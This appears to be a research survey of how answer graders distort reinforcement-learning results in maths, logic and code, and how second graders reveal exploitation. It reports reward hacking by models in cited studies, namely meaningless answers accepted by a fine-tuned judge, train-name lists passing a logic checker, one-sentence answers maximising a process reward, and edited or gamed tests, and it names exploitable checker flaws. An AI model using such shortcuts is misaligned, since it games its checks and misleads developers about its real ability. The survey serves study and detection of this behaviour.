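Some false negatives are hard for the policy to avoid. If the correct answer is a set and the checker cannot read sets, every correct response may get zero reward, and GRPO then learns nothing from that problem. Gupta and Joshi report that checker failures tend to cluster among responses to the same problem, with a correlation of 0.53 across groups of eight, although shared difficulty may explain part of this. They also cite a training study in which repairing false negatives raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46.

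A model can exploit a checker's false positives when a wrong answer is easier to produce than a right one. The off-by-one flaw, which allows errors of 0.01%, is therefore much less exploitable than the approximation flaw that Egashira and colleagues planted, which allowed errors of 10%.

If a problem asks for the solution to an inequality and the checker treats equivalent inequalities and intervals as equal, a policy can get credit by repeating the inequality without solving it. Math-Verify blocks this by rejecting an inequality when the reference answer is an interval, although it accepts an interval when the reference answer is an inequality. Hugging Face says it made the comparison one-sided to prevent reward hacking. Developers can turn off this protection with a single setting.

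Other shortcuts depend on details of the code. If the old leaderboard checker had reduced both the response and the key to 0 whenever an equation ended in "= 0", any such equation would have matched any other. A checker that extracts several candidates and accepts the response if any one of them is right would reward a policy for listing guesses. These flaws could work on many problems, and Li and colleagues found that this condition favoured amplification in a small multiplication experiment. In that experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of grader errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. Li and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether the model already gives the wrongly accepted answers across many problems.

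Hugging Face advises stricter settings when Math-Verify supplies a training reward. These settings stop the program from repairing malformed LaTeX such as "frac13", so the model has to write valid notation to earn the reward. A team that follows this advice in training and uses looser settings for evaluation has two graders that parse answers differently but share comparison code.

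## How much of a reported maths gain depends on the grader?

A researcher can isolate the grader's effect by saving a model's responses and scoring them with several graders. Zhou (2026) did this in *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* with Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model that wrote eight responses to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. The same 4,000 responses scored 18.55% under one grader, 78.15% under another and 96.35% under a third.

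### Three scores for the same responses

The prompt asked the model to finish with a line beginning "Answer:", but Qwen3's developers had trained it to put final answers in \boxed{}, and it often did that instead. Zhou's graders, scorers A, B and C, differ in how they handle such responses.

| Scorer | How it finds the answer | How it compares the answer with the key | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
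| A | "Answer:" line near the end | String match after normalisation | 18.55% | 5.00% |
| B | "Answer:" line, or a box if there is none | String match after normalisation | 78.15% | 73.33% |
| C | Math-Verify's default search | Symbolic comparison | 96.35% | 75.83% |

Scorer A is the checker that comes with DAPO-Math, a widely used set of training problems. Letting it read boxed answers recovered 59.6 points on MATH-500. Moving from B to C recovered another 18.2 points, because C accepted answers such as 0.5 for 1/2 and 2√2 for √8. The larger Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern, scoring 35.05% with A, 71.73% with B and 94.53% with C.

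Zhou attributes the whole 18.2-point gain from B to C to symbolic comparison, but C also searches for the answer differently. AIME offers a rough check because its answers are whole numbers, which rarely need symbolic comparison. The step from B to C added only 2.5 points on AIME 2024 and 1.3 on AIME 2025, so symbolic comparison probably accounts for most of the 18.2 points.

The highest score is not necessarily accurate, because Zhou did not measure false positives. One of the otherwise rejected answers that C accepted was x² − 2x + 1, where the key was (x − 1)². The two are equal, but the answer would be wrong if the problem asked for a factorised expression.

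When formats clash, the grader's mistakes account for only part of the lost score. In an earlier post, *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3 models without their long reasoning mode and varied the answer format requested in the prompt. Qwen3-8B scored 80.5% on MATH-500 when asked for a boxed answer and 60.4% when asked for an "Answer:" line, with a matching grader each time. Across MATH-500 and two years of AIME, the gap was about 19 points, and giving credit for correct boxed answers that the grader had missed closed about half of it. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the gap was about 28 points, and the same correction recovered only 2.7.

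Sang and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar instruction made the models reason worse. That may explain part of the remaining loss, but some could come from the comparison errors Zhou later found, because the "Answer:" condition also used exact string matching.

### One training run, four different results

Zhou calls these scores "base" results, meaning they were measured before a further training method called CRISP was applied. Qwen3-8B's developers had already trained it to reason and to box its answers, so it was not a raw pretrained model.

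CRISP shortens a model's reasoning by training one copy, the student, to match the next-token probabilities of another copy, the teacher. Only the teacher is instructed to be concise. After 100 training steps, a typical MATH-500 response had shrunk from about 4,900 tokens to about 2,050.

Zhou then graded the trained models with A, B and C, and added scorer D. D runs C, then puts whatever follows "Answer:" in a box and runs Math-Verify on the result. A response passes if either attempt succeeds. Zhou reports D's scores as increases over C's and gives an upper limit of 0.73 points for the increase before training, so the table shows ranges for D.

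| Scorer | 8B before CRISP | 8B after CRISP | Change, 8B | Change, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18.55% | 84.97% | +66.4 | +49.1 |
| B | 78.15% | 85.70% | +7.6 | +12.8 |
| C | 96.35% | 93.00% | −3.4 | −3.5 |
| D | 96.4–97.1% | 96.2% | −0.9 to −0.1 | +1.2 to +1.9 |

When Qwen3 wrote more concisely, it dropped decorative LaTeX, writing 1/2 instead of \dfrac{1}{2}, and more often ended with the requested "Answer:" line and no box. Scorer A could then find and match most of the answers. Scorer C began to miss some, because outside a box Math-Verify's default search picks up only numbers and simple arithmetic. Scorer C gave no credit for "Answer: Evelyn" or "Answer: north", even when those answers were right.

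If D is close to the truth, scorer A rejected about 81% of the 8B model's correct responses before training and about 12% afterwards. In the score identity, b fell steeply while p hardly changed.

The model did not exploit a grader here. CRISP's training objective compares two sets of token probabilities and contains no reward for a correct answer. Zhou mentions using scorer D to filter responses during training, so training was not entirely free of grading, but the 8B model's score barely changes under D. The same change in format, not in mathematical ability, produces the 66-point gain under scorer A and the 3-point loss under scorer C.

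Zhou recommends that researchers describe their grader in full and use the same one before and after training. Using the same grader prevents false gains, such as the 18 points someone would report by taking the untrained 8B score from B and the trained score from D. But consistency is not enough, because each row of the table uses a single grader throughout and the measured effect of training still differs by 70 points between rows.

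### Seven papers with low starting scores

A wrong starting score can inflate a gain even if the score after training is accurate. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Several reported large improvements from unusual rewards, such as random numbers or the model's own confidence. In most of them, the untrained model's score was well below what others had measured for it.

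Chandak and colleagues took the higher figures from the model developers' own reports and from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which re-evaluated many open models with one standard set-up. One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), reported that random rewards raised a model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points. Another described training a model on a single example. The last column below shows each gain over Hochlehnert's baseline.

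| Model and reward | Paper's baseline | Hochlehnert's baseline | After training | Reported gain | Gain from higher baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct answers | 49.4% | 64.3% | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random | 49.4% | 64.3% | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, any boxed answer | 49.4% | 64.3% | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one training example | 36.0% | 51.7% | 73.6% | +37.6 | +21.9 |

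The last column compares a trained model in one set-up with an untrained model in another, which weakens the comparison. Chandak and colleagues did not rerun the trained models, whose scores might also have risen in a better set-up. The real gain would then be larger than the table suggests.

Two other results indicate that the correction is still about right for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Shao and colleagues repeated their training with several prompts that gave different starting scores. Three of the prompts led to similar final scores, so a higher starting score meant a smaller gain. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested trained and untrained models under the same conditions. Three models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning scored between 76.5% and 79.4%, or 12 to 15 points above the untrained model. About half of the 29-point gain from correct rewards therefore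 seems to remain when the baseline is measured fairly.

Most of the suspected faults were outside the answer checker. According to a summary by Baobao Algorithm Notes, *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?* blames unsuitable sampling temperatures in several papers and a lack of worked examples in another. Answer format was the main problem in a paper that rewarded a model's confidence. Once the untrained model could use the usual boxed format, it did better on GSM8K than the trained one.

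### The reply about prompts

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team's follow-up post on its random-reward result, attributes the differing baselines to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's extreme sensitivity to prompts and maintains that the main findings hold across several prompts. The full paper gives the untrained model's MATH-500 score under five prompts, along with the share of responses from which the grader could extract an answer.

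| Prompt | Score | Responses with a readable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| The words "Math Problem:" | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| Hochlehnert's | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| From SimpleRL-Zoo, another training project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

Switching from Qwen's default prompt to Hochlehnert's added 12.2 points with no training. This accounts for most of the 14.9-point difference between the two teams' baseline scores, so their graders probably contributed little to it. Readability doesn't fully explain a prompt's effect, because the score rose with "Math Problem:" even though fewer answers were readable than with the default prompt.

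The reply explains why the baselines differ, but it also strengthens the criticism, because a paragraph of placeholder Latin brought the untrained model within two points of the score reached after 300 steps of training with random rewards.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found an equally large effect from the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the template and 72.2% without it. The instruction-tuned version, which had already learned the template, scored 82.2% with it and 83.6% without it. They conclude that much of the untrained model's apparent gain from reinforcement learning comes from adapting to the template.

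### Seeds, sampling and hardware

Some reported gains are too small to distinguish from chance. AIME has 30 problems a year, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, also moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which excludes unlikely tokens, moved them by up to 8. Running one of the models on different computing clusters changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds.

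Their comparison of two evaluation packages, lighteval and evalchemy, comes closest to a test of the grader. The packages can differ in how they extract answers, but also in their prompt templates and the software that runs the model. On AIME 2024, one model scored 26.6% with both packages, while another scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. With only three seeds per model, that 4.5-point difference could easily be noise.

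These problems matter most for models that were already strong. The OpenRS project trained a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged over ten seeds, its three versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the starting model. The standard deviations were between 4.6 and 7.7 points. Of the models trained from that starting model, only DeepScaleR had robust gains across benchmarks, including 8 points on both years of AIME.

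However, chance is a poor explanation for the large MATH-500 gains, because with 500 problems, the 7-billion-parameter models' scores in the re-evaluation mostly had standard deviations below 2 points.

### Why would random rewards help at all?

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so even a 6-point gain is odd. Most other model families showed no such gain. When Shao and colleagues trained Llama and OLMo models on random or incorrect rewards, the models' scores mostly stayed flat or fell.

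In the original paper, Shao and colleagues point to a habit they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it couldn't run the code and made up the output. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training on random rewards, the share of responses with Python rose to more than 90%. The researchers also induced the habit without training, by making each response begin "Let's solve this using Python." This raised the score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence cut the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%, because that model was worse at maths when it used code.

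Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because of clipping, a limit in GRPO that removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set fraction, here 20%, from its previous value in one round of updates. A token with a probability of 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024, which an update can easily reach, but a token at 0.85 has a limit of 1.02, which is above the highest possible probability. Random upward and downward pushes would cancel out on average without clipping, but clipping gives likely tokens more room to rise than unlikely ones, so the model drifts towards what it already tends to do.

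When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the gain disappeared on average, though individual runs varied widely. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler problem with two equally good options. GRPO favoured whichever option was more likely at the start, but a basic policy-gradient method did not.

Wu and colleagues instead propose that the model had memorised the benchmark. In their contamination test, they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B truncated MATH-500 problems. It completed more than half of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly without seeing the missing text. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, it completed none and answered 2% correctly. On this account, random rewards make the model more likely to reproduce answers it has already memorised.

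To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps, which no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and rewarding wrong answers severely damaged its performance. This is good evidence that random rewards don't improve mathematical ability in general, but weaker evidence for memorisation, because long arithmetic differs from competition maths in other ways, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorised answers inside the network, but it treats every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes part of what it sets out to show.

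The two explanations are compatible, since the model's existing tendencies include reciting memorised solutions. Shao and colleagues have moved closer to their critics' position in one respect. In their original abstract, they wrote of "surfacing useful reasoning representations learned during pretraining". In the version for the 2026 ICML conference, they say gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements" and recommend random-reward runs as a control for other methods.

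Comparing results on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 can separate these explanations from a grading effect. Both competitions have the same kind of answer, so a model that has only learned to format its answers should improve on both. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, which took place after Qwen2.5's release, rewarding anything other than correct answers changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Similarly, in Hochlehnert's data, the scores of the three models trained by other teams rose by 2 to 10 points on the 2024 problems and changed by between −0.9 and 2 points on the 2025 ones.

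Memorisation predicts this pattern better than formatting does, but the comparison is not decisive because the 2025 problems were also harder for these models. The untrained model got 8.7% of them right, compared with 20.7% in 2024, so there were fewer correct answers that better formatting could get marked as correct.

### The grader's share

A grader that looks for answers in the wrong place can account for nearly all of a reported gain, as scorer A did for CRISP. A mismatch that large is easy to spot, because 18.55% is an absurdly low score for Qwen3-8B. Errors in comparing answers are harder to notice. A MATH-500 score of 78% looks plausible for this model, but a grader that recognises equivalent expressions gives the same responses 96%.

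For the published reinforcement learning gains, the grader's share is smaller and less certain. The best case to work with is Qwen2.5-Math-7B under its default prompt. Before training, the grader could read an answer in 78.9% of the model's responses and marked 49.4% of all responses correct. If the unreadable responses had been right as often as the readable ones, the untrained model would have scored about 63% with a grader that could read everything. That would remove 13 of the 29 points gained from correct rewards, if the trained model's answers were all readable already. The true figure is probably lower. Shao and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math models are prone to repeating themselves, and a response that loops until it runs out of space may contain no answer at all.

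This estimate overlaps with the effect of the prompt, because a better prompt often works by getting the model to put its answer where the grader checks for it. Only re-grading saved responses can separate the two effects, which is one reason Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish individual responses along with their trained models. The study of differentially private training re-graded its saved responses, and about half of its small gain disappeared.

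On this evidence, the grader alone can plausibly explain up to about half of a typical reported gain on MATH-500 when the untrained model has not learned the expected format, and much less when it has. Nearly all of this comes from correct answers that the grader rejected before training and accepted afterwards. None of these re-gradings tested whether a model had learned to get wrong answers accepted. Testing that would require comparing the training grader with a stricter one as training proceeds.

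## What has a second grader revealed about models trained on maths and logic?

To find out whether a model is learning to exploit its training grader, researchers can save its responses at intervals during training and mark them with a second grader. If the second grader is accurate, the difference between the two scores follows from the score identity:

m − p = (1 − p)a − pb

Rejecting correct responses can only lower the training grader's score relative to the true one, so if its score is higher than the reference grader's, it must be accepting wrong responses. If the gap keeps growing, the policy is usually producing more wrong responses that the training grader accepts. Several teams have compared the two scores on maths and logic tasks, using graders whose flaws nobody had added deliberately.

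### A maths judge that failed after 450 iterations

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide the most complete comparison in maths in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, previously titled *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a large set of maths problems, and changed the grader between runs. One run used only Hugging Face's rule-based checker. The others used a hybrid grader, in which the rules marked every response and a judge model then reviewed those the rules had rejected.

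In the hybrid, the judge checks the responses that the rules reject. It is meant to accept correct answers in unfamiliar notation, such as 45° when the answer key has π/4. But nearly all the wrong answers also go to the judge, so the hybrid gives little protection if the judge has an exploitable flaw.

One of the judges was an unmodified copy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open reasoning model. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy to grade better, using about 20,000 examples in which its verdict matched that of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. On saved responses that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the judge accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%.

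The fine-tuned judge did worse in training than the original. At each checkpoint, the team generated responses to 1,000 training problems and had GPT-4o grade them too. With the fine-tuned judge, the training reward jumped at around iteration 450 and diverged from the GPT-4o reward. The GPT-4o reward later fell steeply, and benchmark accuracy collapsed. Neither the original judge nor the rules alone produced this kind of divergence.

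Most of the exploits were answers with no mathematical content. Many judge models can wrongly accept such answers, including the original DeepSeek judge, which this policy never learned to exploit. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find that judge's flaws. If so, a stronger policy might have found them.

The fine-tuned judge also failed on two other training sets. The rewards diverged at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1, a harder maths set, and at about step 200 on WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance. After the WebInstruct run, the model scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, compared with 36.4% for the untrained model and 41.4% for a model trained with the rules alone.

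These judges had an answer key to compare each response with, which judges applying a rubric often lack.

### How far to trust GPT-4o as the reference

Two people checked 1,000 of GPT-4o's verdicts on saved responses. Their agreement with it had a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That sample came from ordinary models, so it doesn't test GPT-4o on the strange answers that appeared late in training. Still, when the two graders disagree about meaningless text, the one that rejects it is almost certainly right.

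GPT-4o had also provided the verdicts used to fine-tune the judge. The judge had learned to agree with GPT-4o about ordinary answers, but this agreement did not extend to answers unlike any in its fine-tuning data. Two graders may therefore not share an exploitable flaw, even when one was trained on the other's verdicts.

The comparison is less informative about the rules. GPT-4o's reward stayed close to the training reward in the rules-only run, which suggests that the policy did not learn to get wrong answers accepted. But captions in the paper's appendix say the reference reward came from "combining with GPT-4o", which may mean that GPT-4o, like the other judges, graded only the responses that the rules had rejected. If so, any wrong answer the rules accepted also counted as correct in the reference reward, and the comparison could not have exposed it. The saved-response tests are better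 evidence that the rules were hard to exploit, because more than 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct, although those responses came from a model that had not been trained against the rules.

### The best checkpoint hides the collapse

The main results table lists the best checkpoint from each run, graded with a rule-based script.

| Training grader | Average over six benchmarks | Minerva Math |
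|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 41.0% | 25.7% |
| Rules only | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Rules and original DeepSeek judge | 57.3% | 41.2% |
| Rules and fine-tuned DeepSeek judge | 55.6% | 40.4% |
| Rules and general-verifier, another team's fine-tuned judge | 57.0% | 43.0% |

The run that collapsed appears here with a gain of 14.6 points, slightly more than the rules-only run. The gain was real at the checkpoint where the team measured it, but the score doesn't show that further training destroyed it. Huang and colleagues mark the run in the table and show the collapse in a separate graph. A paper that printed only the best scores would give readers no warning, so Gupta and Joshi ask for the final checkpoint as well as the best one in their reporting checklist, and for a reference reward next to the training reward.

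The collapse showed up in the benchmark scores only because the rule-based evaluation script did not have the judge's flaw. If the fine-tuned judge had also marked the benchmarks, it would probably have accepted the same meaningless answers, and the score would have risen as the model got worse.

Changing the evaluation grader also changed the ranking of the runs. In an earlier version of the paper, Huang and colleagues re-graded the Minerva Math results with GPT-4o, a comparison that the latest version omits. The rules-only run scored lowest of the four trained runs under the rule-based script, with 37.5%, but highest under GPT-4o, with 53.3%. The untrained model's score rose from 25.7% to 39.0%, so the measured gain of the rules-only run grew from 11.8 points to 14.3.

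Adding a judge to the training grader appeared to improve results on Minerva Math when rules scored the answers, but to worsen them when GPT-4o did. This is a different effect from exploitation, because a model that had learned to exploit the rules, or just to use the notation they accept most reliably, should look better under rule-based grading, and the rules-only run looked worse.

Chance may explain much of the reordering. Minerva Math has only 272 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 3 points, and the rule-based scores of the four trained runs span only 5.5 points. The scores GPT-4o gave were higher than the rule-based ones by about 13 points for the untrained model and 16 for the rules-only run, gaps too large to be explained by chance. The extra points probably come from correct answers that the rules could not match, though GPT-4o may also have accepted some wrong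 answers.

### Logic puzzles with the names changed

Graders made entirely of code can be exploited, just as language-model graders can. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied SLR-Bench, a set of logic puzzles with a code grader. Each puzzle describes several trains and states which travel east and which travel west. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

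The grader applies the rule in the response to the trains in the puzzle and checks that every train gets the right direction. It does not compare the response with a reference answer, because many differently written rules can be equivalent. A response can pass the check by listing the eastbound trains by name, without explaining what distinguishes them from the others. Some models wrote the list openly, while others put it in the form of a rule, with one condition for each named car.

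To catch this, Helff and colleagues added a second check that renames all the trains and cars but keeps their colours, sizes and other attributes. A rule about red cars still works after the change, but a list of the old names does not. They counted a response as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed the second.

Failing the second check is strong evidence of a shortcut, because a general rule wouldn't depend on anything the renaming changes. Passing it is weaker evidence of good reasoning, because a rule about the wrong attribute can pass both checks, for example when the only train with a red car is also the only one with a short car.

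Helff and colleagues compared the two checks by training two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open reasoning model, for about 500 steps each. One copy earned its reward from the original check and the other from the renamed one, with everything else kept the same. The team tracked both rewards in both runs, on a scale with a maximum of 10.

In the run with the original check, the two rewards rose together until about step 250. After that, the original reward kept climbing and the renamed reward levelled off. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points, more than a third of the scale. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero. Since nothing else differed, this is good evidence that the grader caused the shortcuts, although the experiment included only one run per grader and one model size.

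A developer with only the original check would have seen steady progress in the second half of training, when the model was mainly getting better at passing that check without finding a general rule. Testing on new puzzles would not have revealed this, because a model can list the eastbound trains in any puzzle.

Helff and colleagues also ran both checks on models that other organisations had already trained. The table shows some of their results on the hardest 250 puzzles. The last column adds the shortcuts to the correct answers, which gives the score under the original check alone.

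| Model | Score with renamed check | Shortcuts | Score with original check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | about 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | about 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | about 77% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | about 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | about 1% |

The original check reverses the order of the three GPT-5 models. It puts GPT-5 nano, the smallest and cheapest, 27 points ahead of GPT-5, although GPT-5 nano found a general rule for only about eight of the 250 puzzles.

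More reasoning led GPT-5 mini to take more shortcuts. Across all 1,000 puzzles, it took none at low effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort. Shortcuts were also much more common on hard puzzles than on easy ones, as one would expect if models fall back on listing the trains when they can't find a rule.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because none of the eight models they believe were trained without it took any. This evidence is weaker than the training experiment because OpenAI does not publish how it trains its models. The classification of the GPT models is therefore partly a guess, and nobody outside the company knows whether it used a grader like this one.

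RLVR alone is clearly not enough to produce shortcuts either. All three Olmo models had RLVR, but two took no shortcuts. The third, Olmo-3.1 32B, took 13 in 1,000 cases after a longer run of the same training as Olmo-3 32B. This is consistent with longer training against an imperfect grader making shortcuts more likely, but the effect is small.

### Rewarding reasoning that sounds right

A process reward model is a neural network that scores each step of a solution instead of the final answer, which in principle gives more useful feedback than a single verdict at the end. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such a model is the only source of reward in *Reward Under Attack*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024 and used the answer key as the second grader.

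With a process reward model from Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%.

Tiwari and colleagues then tried to find out what the Skywork model was rewarding. They reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems but kept the mathematics the same.

| Responses | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
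| After training, then rephrased | 0.472 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395-point gain, or 43%. It has little effect on ordinary solutions, lowering the scores from a larger Skywork model by only 0.02 on average in a separate test. So the lost reward probably came from phrasing that the policy had learned during training.

Judged by the answer key, nearly the whole gain was false, because the policy solved almost none of its training problems. Tiwari and colleagues attribute 57% of the gain to the content of the solutions because it survived a change of wording, but that doesn't mean the content was correct. The rephrasing test only separates out the other 43%, which came from style.

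A second process reward model, from the Qwen team, failed in another way. It checks each step for errors and gives the solution the score of its worst step. Within 100 training steps, the policy was getting the maximum reward of 1.0 with zero accuracy. It had learned to write one introductory sentence and stop, so the response contained no mathematical claims that could be wrong.

The Qwen grader had looked robust before training. When Tiwari and colleagues used an optimisation program to search for text that would raise its scores on flawed solutions, the scores went down. The policy then found a different weakness, which the search was not designed to detect. As with the fine-tuned maths judge, a good result on fixed responses did not predict what would happen in training.

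The difficulty of AIME for a model with 1.5 billion parameters probably made the failure more extreme, but it isn't the whole explanation. If the policy almost never solves a problem, it has few correct solutions to reinforce, and exploiting the grader may be the only way to earn more reward. However, Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the policy started out solving most of the problems in GSM8K, a school-level benchmark. Training it with a process reward model as the grader cut its accuracy from 71.1% to 31.2%.

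### Imperfect graders that the policy did not exploit

The same kind of comparison has also found no sign of exploitation with some graders. Huang and colleagues repeated their DeepScaleR training with xVerify-3B-Ia, a judge trained to give its verdict directly instead of reasoning first. It resisted meaningless answers far better than the judges that wrote out their reasoning. At step 550 the training reward was 0.5555 and the GPT-4o reward was 0.5527, and the gap was no more than 0.004 at any reported checkpoint. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 6.9% at step 50 to 21.7%. A judge model can evidently work as a training grader, at least for this policy and this length of training.

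Arunkumar and colleagues found a similar mix of outcomes in their access-control experiments, where an exact checker scored every explanation. They tried seven kinds of imperfect grader, including the one that ignored padding. A language-model judge and a grader that could not distinguish closely related features did no harm. Both made mistakes but still tended to rank better explanations above worse ones, and GRPO depends on that ranking.

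Another of their graders checked only whether the model made the right decision, allow or block, and ignored its reasons. Almost every response passed from the start, so 137 of the 150 training steps had no effect. By the end, the training score was 1.000, while the exact score had fallen slightly from 0.731 to 0.714. This gap is slightly wider than the one that padding produced, but the policy had not learned to exploit anything. To detect exploitation, researchers need to know how the gap changed during training as well as how large it was at the end.

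In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) report the clearest negative result for a shared grader. They trained Qwen3-4B to disprove false mathematical statements, made by removing a condition from a true theorem. For example, "every prime greater than 2 is odd" becomes false without "greater than 2", and the counterexample is 2. For each statement, a language model wrote a short program that tests whether a proposed counterexample meets the remaining conditions but not the conclusion.

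These programs supplied both the training reward and the test score. On 201 held-out statements, the success rate rose from 30% to 50%. To check whether the gain was real, one of the researchers examined 177 of the programs' verdicts on responses from several models.

| Verdict | Checked | Confirmed by the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 101 | 99 |
| Rejected | 76 | 74 |

They found no evidence of exploitation. Two of the 101 accepted answers were wrong, so the true error rate could be as high as about 7%. Even at that rate, wrong answers would account for only about 3.5 of the 50 percentage points, much less than the 20-point gain.

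The audit has two weaknesses. The only person who checked the verdicts was an author of the paper. The sample also mixed responses from different runs and training configurations, so it can't show whether the error rate rose during training. Such a rise would be the clearest sign of exploitation.

These graders may also be harder to exploit, for two reasons. Each program tests the mathematical property that the task is about, whereas the train checker tests only a consequence of having a good rule. And each statement has its own program, so a trick that works on one may fail on the next. The multiplication experiment by Li, Pandey and Chen suggests that training tends to suppress such isolated errors.

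An accurate grader did not prevent every kind of damage. Before the reinforcement learning, Zouak and colleagues fine-tuned the model on counterexamples to false statements, with no true statements among the examples. When they gave it true theorems in the same prompt format, the share it identified as true fell from 27% to zero. Reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward raised this to 66%, but a reward with partial credit raised it only to 33%. The two versions found counterexamples at similar rates, 46% and 49%. A second grader for counterexamples, however accurate, could not have revealed the gap between 66% and 33%, because it appeared only when the researchers tested the model on true theorems.

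## Do shared test suites hide the same problem in code?

A test suite checks a program only on the inputs it includes, so a wrong program can pass. This makes scores from weak suites too high, but the inflation doesn't always grow during training. In a controlled experiment with ordinary coding problems, wrong programs made up about the same share of accepted programs throughout training. In another experiment, where models could edit the tests, one model ended up passing almost every time without solving the task.

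### Honest mistakes and gamed tests

Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. It makes an honest attempt, using a loop that starts with 0 as the largest number so far and replaces it whenever a bigger one appears. The function works for the list 3, 9, 4, but a bug makes it return 0 for −5, −2. A suite with only three tests may well contain no list of negative numbers, in which case the program earns the full reward.

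A model can also write a program just to pass the tests. The program might contain stored answers for the tested inputs, or the model might change the tests if it has access to the file. The grader gives these programs the same reward as one with an accidental bug that the tests miss, and both are false positives.

A larger test suite will often reject both programs, so a rejection doesn't show which kind of program it was. For this reason, *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) does not count a program as gaming just because it passes the tests a model can see and fails hidden ones. A person or another grader has to look at how the program passed.

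### Training on three tests or a hundred

MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem. Its extension, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang used this difference to measure how a weak test suite affects training.

Zhang trained ten copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, with GRPO on the same 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps. Five copies were rewarded using the original tests and five using the extra tests, with everything else the same. Zhang preregistered the main hypotheses and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data.

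The original tests accepted about 58.8% of the programs that the models wrote during training, and the extra tests accepted about 50.4%, a difference of 8.37 points. False positives explain this difference. In the runs with the original tests, 8.8% of all programs passed those tests but failed the extra ones.

Zhang then used the extra tests to score every model on 292 held-out problems, 128 from MBPP and 164 from a similar collection, HumanEval+. The models trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the others, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had decided in advance that a gap below 1.5 points would count as harmless. Both groups outscored the untrained model, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and by 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, so the small gap does not mean that both had failed to learn.

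The weak suite therefore inflated the score without any detectable loss of ability. It also distorted the score much more than the gain from training. About 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, in both the first and last quarters of training, so early and late scores were too high by about the same proportion. If the share of programs passing both suites rose by 3 points, the original tests would show a rise of about 3.5.

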